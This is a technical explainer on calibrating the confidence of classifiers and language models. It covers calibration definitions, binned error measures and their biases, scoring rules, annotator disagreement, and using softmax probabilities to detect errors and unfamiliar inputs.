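# Calibration of predictive models, from image classifiers to language models

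## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A predictive model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its predictions match how often those predictions turn out to be right. If it rains on about 80% of the days for which a weather service gives an 80% chance of rain, the service's forecasts are calibrated, at least at that level. Likewise, an image classifier is calibrated at that level if it correctly labels about 80% of the pictures for which it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way a century ago. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea around 2000, and interest grew quickly once deep neural networks began to make decisions that people had to rely on.

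### From logits to confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Take a neural network that must label a photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox. From the pixels it computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, and they are not yet probabilities. Suppose that one photograph produces the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

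pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to about 63, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The network predicts cat, the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.87.

Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the softmax outputs, but multiplying the logits does. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 to 8, 4 and 0 keeps the same prediction but raises its confidence from 0.87 to 0.98. Two networks can therefore agree on every label and differ widely in confidence. The softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to one, so one has to check against data whether predictions made with 0.87 confidence are right 87% of the time.

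### Two definitions

Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A fraction p of the predictions a calibrated model makes with confidence p should be correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. A model as a whole is called overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

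The definition applies to groups of predictions. A single photograph either shows a cat or does not, and neither outcome proves a confidence of 0.87 wrong. The probability in the formula is also taken over a particular population of inputs, so a model that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another.

This first definition looks only at the predicted class, and for that reason many researchers call it top-label calibration. A stronger definition covers the full vector of probabilities f(X) that the model outputs for an input X:

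P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = qₖ for every class k and every vector q.

Of all the photographs that receive the output above, 87% must then be cats, 12% dogs and 2% foxes. The definitions are equivalent for two classes but can differ for three, as Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, using a toy model that produces six outputs equally often.

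| Model's output | True class frequencies for that output | How often the top class is right |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row, and the last column averages 0.6, so top-label calibration holds, but full-vector calibration fails in every row. The toy model also satisfies class-wise calibration, an intermediate condition that checks the probabilities of each class separately. For example, class 1 receives 0.1 in the first two rows, and its true frequency in those rows averages 0.1.

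The difference can matter in practice. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose camera system gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9. How the car should drive depends on whether the remaining 0.1 belongs to a person or an animal, but top-label calibration concerns only the 0.9.

Most studies use the weaker form anyway, mainly because the stronger one needs too much data. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, a two-class model has 11 possible outputs, a three-class model 66, a five-class model 1,001 and a ten-class model 92,378. Each output would need its own group of test cases, large enough to estimate frequencies from. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, consider full-vector calibration infeasible to achieve or verify once there are four or five classes. The top-label check needs only about ten groups for any number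 of classes, because it uses just the probability of the predicted class and whether the prediction was right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that some classifiers report only that probability.

Gupta and Ramdas object to the weaker form. Suppose that a diagnostic model names disease A for half of its patients and disease B for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. It is right about A 20% of the time and about B every time. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so it passes, but 0.6 is far too high for patients told they have A and far too low for those told they have B. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy matched closely, but the network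 was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. They propose requiring calibration separately for each predicted class. (Confusingly, they use the name "top-label calibration" only for this stricter condition and call the older one "confidence calibration".) The objection seems right for anyone who acts on a single diagnosis. It has less force for comparing whole models, though a good average can still hide errors that cancel out.

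### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Consider three models that each label 79 of 100 pictures correctly.

Three image classifiers each label 79 of 100 pictures correctly. The first gives every picture a confidence of 0.79. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling its correct answers from its mistakes. The second gives 0.95 to 60 pictures, of which it gets 57 right, and 0.55 to the other 40, of which it gets 22 right. It is also calibrated, and its confidence shows a user which answers are more likely to be wrong. The third gives 0.999 to each of its correct answers and 0.99 to each of its mistakes. It is grossly overconfident, but a cutoff at 0.995 would separate all its correct answers from its mistakes.

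Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the confidence's absolute level. The second model has partial discrimination, and the third has perfect discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC and calibration by a calibration error. Accuracy is a separate property, since all three models are equally accurate despite these differences.

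The scores that statisticians use to grade forecasts contain the same division. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes how the expected penalty splits into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss comes from the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and refinement loss from giving the same probabilities to cases that belong to different classes. A function that replaces each output with the frequency observed for it can in principle remove all calibration loss. It could repair the third model by mapping 0.999 to 1 and 0.99 to 0. It can do nothing for the first model, which gives every case the same output, because the replacement would also be the same for every case.

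### What calibrated probabilities are for

The most common use of calibrated confidence is to decide when a machine should hand a case to a person. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a physician. Guo and colleagues add the example of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstacle.

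The best cutoff depends on the costs of a wrong answer and of a review. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 10 units and a physician's review costs 1. Accepting the model's answer at confidence p then costs 10(1 − p) on average, so the system should defer or abstain whenever p is below 0.9. This rule depends on accurate probabilities. If answers above 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, each accepted answer costs 2.5 units on average, more than twice the cost of a review.

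Some forms of deferral don't need calibration. A clinic with time to review the 50 least certain of 1,000 scans only needs the model to rank scans well by certainty, which is called discrimination. The clinic needs calibration if it wants to set the review threshold in advance by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a review, or to know how many errors will remain in the scans it doesn't review.

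The relative harm of different errors can also change the prediction itself. If deleting a genuine email does four times the harm of letting a junk one through, a filter should delete only when the probability of junk exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues give the general rule, in which the threshold is the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of one false positive and one false negative. The threshold also needs adjusting when class frequencies change. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases should use a threshold of 0.2 where positives are four times as frequent as negatives. If the probabilities are calibrated, these thresholds can be calculated directly; otherwise, someone has to search for a new threshold on labelled data every time the harms or frequencies change.

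Calibration also puts the outputs of different systems on a common scale, so engineers can combine them. Guo and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which combines a network's probabilities for sounds with a language model's probabilities for words.

### Shifted inputs and foreign inputs

All of this assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those used to test it. They can differ in two ways, and papers often call both "out-of-distribution".

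Distribution shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the set of possible labels unchanged. The cat, dog and fox network might receive blurred photographs, or cartoons of dogs. A correct answer still exists, so one can still measure calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) example, in the narrower sense, comes from a source other than the training data and usually belongs to none of the classes. If the network receives a photograph of a bicycle, every answer it can give is wrong, so its confidence should be zero. But the largest of three probabilities that sum to one is at least a third. No correction to the softmax probabilities can fix that, so the sensible goal is to detect the bicycle and withhold the prediction.

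Minderer and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for test sets of the first kind. Their test sets are versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with added blur and compression artefacts, or with cartoons and sculptures in place of photographs. Silva Filho and colleagues list distributional shifts and out-of-distribution inputs as separate topics, both outside their survey. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because whoever writes the labels decides whether a sculpture of a dog counts as a dog, but a result about one kind of input may not hold for the other.

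### Before the deep networks

Silva Filho and colleagues trace the subject to weather forecasting and reproduce a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. It groups 123 rain forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide and compares each band with how often it rained. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them. In 1950 Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they didn't believe. By the 1970s meteorologists had settled on "reliability" as their word for calibration, and the word is still used in the name of the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability.

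In machine learning the problem first arose with models that produced no probabilities at all. A support vector machine, a leading type of classifier in the 1990s, separates two classes with a boundary and outputs a signed distance f from it. Platt (1999) left the trained machine as it was and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the distance into a probability:

P(Y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

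A and B are the values that make the observed labels most probable. With A = −2 and B = 0, a point on the boundary gets 0.5 and a point at distance 1 gets 0.88. The fit requires labelled cases that the machine has not trained on, because a machine that separates its training data perfectly would otherwise yield a curve that jumps straight from 0 to 1.

Neural networks did not seem to need such help. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training cases for each. Support vector machines and boosted trees pushed their probabilities away from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats every feature of the input as independent evidence, pushed them towards the extremes. The neural networks' probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Correction helped them a little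 on one problem and risked making them slightly worse on the others. The finding was narrower than its later reputation suggests, because the networks were small, the problems had only two classes, and the plots showed the best-calibrated of the many networks trained for each problem.

Networks soon became far deeper and were trained to distinguish hundreds of classes, and researchers studied how reliable their probabilities still were in two lines of work. The first began in 2016, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested whether the largest softmax probability is lower on mistakes and on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples than on correct predictions. This is a test of discrimination, which does not require calibration. The second grew quickly after Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks were no longer calibrated and looked for a way to correct them after training.

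## How is miscalibration measured, and when does the measurement mislead?

Two predictions rarely have the same confidence, so researchers usually measure a network's calibration by sorting its predictions into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The choice of bins can change the result, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion.

### Reliability diagrams and binned errors

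A classifier's reliability diagram has one point for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident.

Suppose that a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.70, and 28 of those are right. The classifier's reliability diagram has one point below the diagonal, with an accuracy of 0.85 at confidence 0.95, and one point on it. As Guo and colleagues point out, a reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains. This one would look the same if the overconfident bin held 20 predictions, 17 of them right, instead of 60.

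Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the bin sizes into account:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Several variants use the same gaps. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10, and Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses. Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count more. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.10²) = 0.077. Class-wise versions repeat the calculation for each class's probability and average the results.

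The AUROC measures discrimination, which none of these numbers does. It compares each of the 79 right answers with each of the 21 wrong ones, for a total of 1,659 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 612 pairs, and 795 pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives (612 + 397.5) / 1,659, or about 0.61, only a little better than guessing.

### Scores that need no bins

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) grade each prediction separately:

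Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ)

In the Brier score, pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives class k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the NLL, pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability of the true class. A network gave the photograph probabilities of 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.02 for fox. If the photograph shows a cat, the Brier score is 0.03 and the NLL is 0.14. If it shows a dog, they are 1.53 and 2.1. The Brier score of a single prediction can't exceed 2, but the NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the NLL of a whole dataset.

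Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.27 for a forecast of 0.95. The absolute difference is not a proper score, because a forecaster can lower it on average by exaggerating. Its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

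For the example of 100 predictions, the table below shows the effect of changing every confidence of 0.95 to 0.85, the accuracy in that bin. The Brier score and NLL here depend only on each prediction's confidence and whether the predicted class was right.

| Measure | Original confidences | After changing 0.95 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.077 | 0 |
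| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.1665 | 0.1605 |
| NLL | 0.540 | 0.498 |

The Brier score falls by 0.006, which is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The remaining 0.1605 is refinement loss, which no change to the confidence levels can remove. Refinement loss makes up most of the score here, so a more accurate model can easily have a better Brier score despite worse calibration.

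Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) state in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for any score whose expected value is minimized only by predicting the true probability, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected score.

Most classifiers are trained on NLL, a proper score. This produces calibration if training can reach the true probabilities, but real models can represent only some functions and may end up miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally frequent classes and a single input number. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 between −1 and 3, so the true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above it. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which is too high in the right half of the overlap and too low beyond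 it. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has a lower NLL.

### Two biases in opposite directions

Binning can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.92 and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 93% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.05.

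Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never raises the measured calibration error when data are unlimited. They also showed that any choice of bins can give a measured error of zero when the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test on ImageNet, they used 20,000 images to correct a classifier's confidences and another 25,000 to measure its root-mean-square calibration error. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

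However, finer bins each contain fewer predictions, so their measured accuracy is noisier, and ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model made 100 predictions with the same confidences as in the first example, 60 at 0.95 and 40 at 0.70. On average, 57 of the first group and 28 of the second would be correct, but the counts in any one sample would usually be a little higher or lower by chance. The model's ECE would average about 0.036, more than half of the overconfident model's 0.06.

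Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this effect in simulations where they knew the true error. In one, they gave a perfectly calibrated model the same spread of confidences as a real image classifier and drew a million samples of 200 predictions each. ECE with the usual 15 equal-width bins consistently indicated substantial miscalibration. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so small ECE values need the most caution. They also found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. The best number also depends on the model's true calibration curve, which is what one is trying to measure.

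The noise would matter less for comparisons if it affected every model equally, but it doesn't. Minderer and colleagues derived the bias in the squared gap of a bin with nᵢ predictions:

bias = (1/nᵢ) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A])

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. For a bin with accuracy a, Var[A] is a(1 − a), which is largest at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The covariance lowers the bias further when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones within the bin.

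Confidence barely varies within a narrow bin, so the bias is roughly a(1 − a)/nᵢ. Minderer and colleagues tested on 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 100 bins, or 400 photographs per bin. In a perfectly calibrated bin of that size, noise alone produces a root-mean-square gap of 0.025 at 50% accuracy and 0.011 at 95%. Many of their classifiers had measured ECEs between 0.01 and 0.03, so the difference between those two noise levels matters.

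They demonstrated the consequence on a family of image classifiers that differed in size and amount of training. After temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, ECE and classification error were almost linearly related, but the direction of the relationship depended on the number of bins. Extra bins inflate ECE most for the less accurate models, so the more accurate models can appear worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many. The derivation uses squared gaps rather than the absolute gaps of ordinary ECE, but the plot shows the same effect in ordinary ECE. A claim that accuracy helps or harms calibration is weak if it rests on results from only one choice of bin count.

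### Less biased estimates

One easy improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which contain equal numbers of predictions. Modern classifiers give most inputs a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the last bin and leave others almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave more accurate estimates with every bin-based method they tested.

They also proposed choosing the number of bins by starting with two equal-mass bins and adding more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reasoned that accuracy should rise with confidence in any sensibly trained model, so a fall probably means that the bins have become too small. They then tested each measure by using it to choose among three post-hoc corrections for ten trained networks. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and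 the new measure did so for seven. That best estimate came from curves fitted to the data, so it is itself approximate.

Another approach estimates the noise and subtracts it. Kumar and colleagues analysed a method of this kind from meteorology. For each bin, with s the stated confidence, ŷ the observed accuracy and m the number of predictions, it replaces the squared gap with

(s − ŷ)² − ŷ(1 − ŷ) / (m − 1)

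In the example of 100 predictions, this lowers the root-mean-square calibration error from 0.077 to 0.050. The correction also reduces the number of test cases needed, from roughly proportional to the number of bins to proportional to the square root of that number. But it can't recover errors that cancel within a bin, so Kumar and colleagues recommend that a model output only a limited set of probabilities, so that each can have its own bin.

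A small corrected estimate of calibration error doesn't establish that a model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) compared such estimates with statistical tests of calibration on three image datasets and found no clear relation between the two.

ECE is also flawed even with unlimited data, because a tiny change in a model's outputs can change it greatly. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats and a model gives every photograph a cat probability of 0.5, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If the probability rises to 0.501 for the cat photographs and falls to 0.499 for the others, then all the photographs at 0.501 show cats and none at 0.499 do. The exact calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, although the model has become slightly more informative.

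Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed a measure without this jump in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). It is the distance from the model's predictions to those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In this case, that distance is at most 0.001. But *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) reports that predictions and outcomes alone don't determine this distance, so researchers have to estimate a related quantity instead.

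One such quantity is smooth calibration error. It multiplies each difference between outcome and prediction by a weight between −1 and 1, averages the products and takes the largest average that any permitted weights can produce. The weights may depend only on the prediction and must change gradually with it. Predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 therefore get almost the same weight, and the error in the cat example is only about 0.0005. Błasiok and colleagues note that smooth calibration error can be estimated quickly from relatively little data.

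Most studies still report ECE, so the practical safeguard is to report it alongside other measures. Minderer and colleagues repeated their comparisons with different bins and variants of ECE, and with the Brier score and NLL. Because these last two closely follow classification error, the researchers also compared how far each model's score was above or below the value expected from its accuracy. Rankings by ECE alone sometimes changed with the variant, but the set of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration rarely changed.

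### When people disagree about the right answer

Every measure so far assumes that each input has one correct label. In many datasets that label is the majority vote of several annotators. If 70 of 100 people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 30 see a dog, the dataset records only "cat". A model that gives cat a probability of 0.7 matches the annotators, but over many such photographs it will look underconfident, because the recorded label is always "cat".

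*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting a model with majority-vote labels can make its calibration worse when annotators disagree. The paper used artificial data in three clusters. Annotators agreed completely about two of them and split 70 to 30 over the middle one. Temperature scaling fitted to the votes reduced ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random in proportion to the annotators' answers. The votes made the middle cluster look certain, so the correction raised the model's confidence when it should have lowered it.

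They then used real annotations. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For each of about 3,100 sentence pairs, ChaosNLI has 100 judgments of whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives ECE, in per cent, measured against randomly drawn annotator labels.

| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature fitted to votes | Temperature fitted to all annotations |
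|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 |

Fitting to votes helped here, unlike in the artificial case, but it left roughly three to five times as much error as fitting the same single number to all the annotations. Tao and colleagues also tested two sets of skin images with simulated annotators, for a total of eight combinations of dataset and network. In seven of them, a much more flexible correction fitted to votes did worse than temperature scaling, so the problem seems to be the labels rather than the method. Using one randomly chosen annotation per example instead came within 0.6 percentage points of using all of them in every combination.

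Baan and colleagues object that ECE has no clear meaning when annotators disagree, because no single answer is right. Tao and colleagues cite this objection but keep ECE as a measure of the overconfidence a user would notice when comparing the model with one randomly chosen annotator. They also compute the Brier score and NLL against the full distribution of answers. Whether that distribution is the right target depends on the task. It seems right for the meaning of an ambiguous sentence, but if a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, the model's probability should match the biopsy results rather than the doctors' opinions.

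*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares how much error results from using single labels in vision and in language. For nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full distribution of human answers, then scored both against that distribution. The difference in Brier score averaged 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.079 on ChaosNLI, about 28 times as much. The paper attributes this to greater ambiguity in language, since people often disagree about what a sentence implies but seldom about whether a photograph shows a truck.

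That explanation is plausible, but the ratio is probably too high. ChaosNLI consists of sentence pairs chosen for their ambiguity, while CIFAR-10H covers an entire ordinary test set. The largest differences came from small language models that were right only 50–53% of the time on a three-way choice. Dogah also fitted the two temperatures on different examples, so the gap may partly reflect the change of data. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same examples and found equivalent differences of 0.002 to 0.004 on CIFAR-10H and 0.017 to 0.020 on ChaosNLI. The gap is still larger for language, but by a factor of about six.

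## Can a classifier's own probabilities reveal its mistakes and unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier that is overconfident on average may still be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether that difference is large enough to expose mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Their detector uses only the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the network's confidence in its predicted class, so it requires no retraining or other change to the network.

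### Two detection tasks

Error detection means predicting whether a trained classifier has labelled a test example correctly, and OOD detection means predicting whether the example comes from a different source than the training data. For both tasks, Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a classifier on two groups of examples (right and wrong answers for error detection, familiar and unfamiliar inputs for OOD detection) and recorded the MSP of each example. The detector flags every example whose MSP falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, it would accept the cat photograph that the cat, dog and fox network gave an MSP of 0.87, and flag a bicycle that the network labelled a dog with an MSP of 0.6.

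No single cutoff suits every use, so they compared the groups across all cutoffs. They reported the AUROC in per cent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The share of correct decisions would be a poor summary because their digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of test images, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 98.3% of the time.

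### Why the base rate matters

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of a classifier's mistakes and 10% of its right answers. Among 1,000 answers that include 200 mistakes, it flags 160 mistakes and 80 right answers, so its precision is 67%. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are mistakes, it flags 16 mistakes and 98 right answers, and its precision drops to 14%. The AUROC can be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the two flagging rates at each cutoff.

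A detector that guesses has an AUPR about equal to the base rate of the positive group, so an AUPR means little without that base rate. The AUPR, unlike the AUROC, also depends on which group counts as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore computed the AUPR twice for each test, once with each group as positive, and reported the guessing level next to each value.

They added the AUPR because they considered the AUROC less suitable when one group is much larger than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, had warned that plots of the two flagging rates can give a deceptive impression of performance on such data. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common conclusion that the AUPR is generally the better measure when positive cases are rare.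 They derive

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − P(negative) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive example, FPR(t) is the share of negative examples that score above t, and P(score > t) is the share of all examples that do. The AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. The AUPR divides by P(score > t), which gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few examples score higher. It therefore suits a clinic that can review only its few most suspicious scans. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the measures should depend on this kind of practical need rather than on how rare the positive cases are.

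### Results on images

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The table shows how well the MSP separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Test set | Wrong answers | AUROC | AUPR for errors (guessing level) | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86% |
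| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93 | 43 (5) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87 | 62 (21) | 66% |

The AUROC falls as the classifier's error rate rises. The AUPR is highest on CIFAR-100, but mistakes there are about twelve times as common as on MNIST, which raises the score that guessing would get. The AUPR is 28 times the guessing level on MNIST but only three times on CIFAR-100. When correct answers are the positive group, the AUPR on MNIST is 100, but guessing gives 98.

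For OOD detection they showed the same networks images from other datasets, as well as random noise.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 96 | 86% |
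| MNIST | Typeface letters | 85 | 92% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83% |

The digit network gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. Most real digits received even higher confidence, so the AUROC for separating them from the noise was still 90. Gaussian noise was harder to detect than handwritten characters from another dataset, while uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely, was easier.

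For these results, Hendrycks and Gimpel counted only correctly classified test images as familiar, a choice that became important later. (Elsewhere they mention all test images, but the base rates fit the narrower group. Against noise, familiar images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 test and 43% of the CIFAR-100 test, although both datasets have 10,000 test images.) Leaving out the misclassified images makes the task easier, since the network's confidence on them tends to be low too.

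### Results on text and speech

The MSP was less consistent on text. A simple classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative was wrong on 12% of them, and the MSP detected those errors with an AUROC of 82. It was better at detecting reviews from other sources, with AUROCs of 95 for product reviews and 94 for snippets by professional film critics. Product reviews can still be labelled positive or negative, though, so the inputs have shifted but the labels remain valid.

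Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested unfamiliar inputs that were closer to the training data. They trained classifiers to sort texts by subject, leaving some subjects out of the training data. The AUROC for detecting texts on the omitted subjects was 92 when they left out two of eight news subjects and 95 when they left out twelve of 52, but only 75 when they left out five of 20 internet discussion groups. Detecting ordinary errors on the remaining discussion groups was easier, with an AUROC of 89.

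The weakest results came from a network trained on newspaper text to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Its AUROC for detecting errors on newspaper text was 96. The AUROC for telling newspaper text from tweets was 80, and for telling it from weblogs just 61. Weblogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, and the detector judges each word separately, with only the surrounding words as context. Many words in a weblog could equally have come from a newspaper. The network's average confidence was 93% on weblogs and 81% on tweets. If it labels most weblog words correctly, its high confidence on them is largely justified and may not be a fault, even though it lowers the AUROC.

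For speech, they used a network that converts recordings of English into a sequence of speech sounds. The network outputs a "blank" symbol between sounds, and at most moments it does so with high confidence, whatever the recording. They therefore removed the blank's logit before applying the softmax. The MSP then detected recordings with added street, car, restaurant and other noise with AUROCs of 98 to 100, and Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85. The added noise left the speakers clearly audible but more than doubled the network's transcription errors. They did not test error detection on speech, because a transcription can be wrong to varying degrees.

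### A detector that reconstructs the input

Their second method uses more than the classifier's final probabilities. They added a decoder that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal layers, and trained the decoder and classifier together on normal examples. They then froze both and added what they called an abnormality module, which scores how normal an input is using the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, along with other signals from the network. They trained this module on clean training examples labelled as normal and distorted copies labelled as abnormal.

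On digits, the average AUROC for OOD detection rose from 93 with the MSP to 100 with the module. On speech, with a different network from the one above, it rose from 80 to 97. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the speech module on artificial hiss and rumble and tested it on airport and restaurant noise, so it could detect kinds of distortion it had not been trained on. The module still had an advantage in the comparison, because it had seen examples of abnormal inputs and the MSP uses none. They also report that the module did not beat the MSP on every task.

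The module flagged distorted recordings that the second speech network handled almost as well as clean ones. The network mislabelled 29.7% of the short sound frames in the ordinary test set and 30.4% in the distorted recordings, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. The flags are useful to an engineer who wants to know that a microphone has moved to an airport, but someone using them to decide which answers to trust would discard answers about as good as the usual ones.

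### A useful ranking of misleading probabilities

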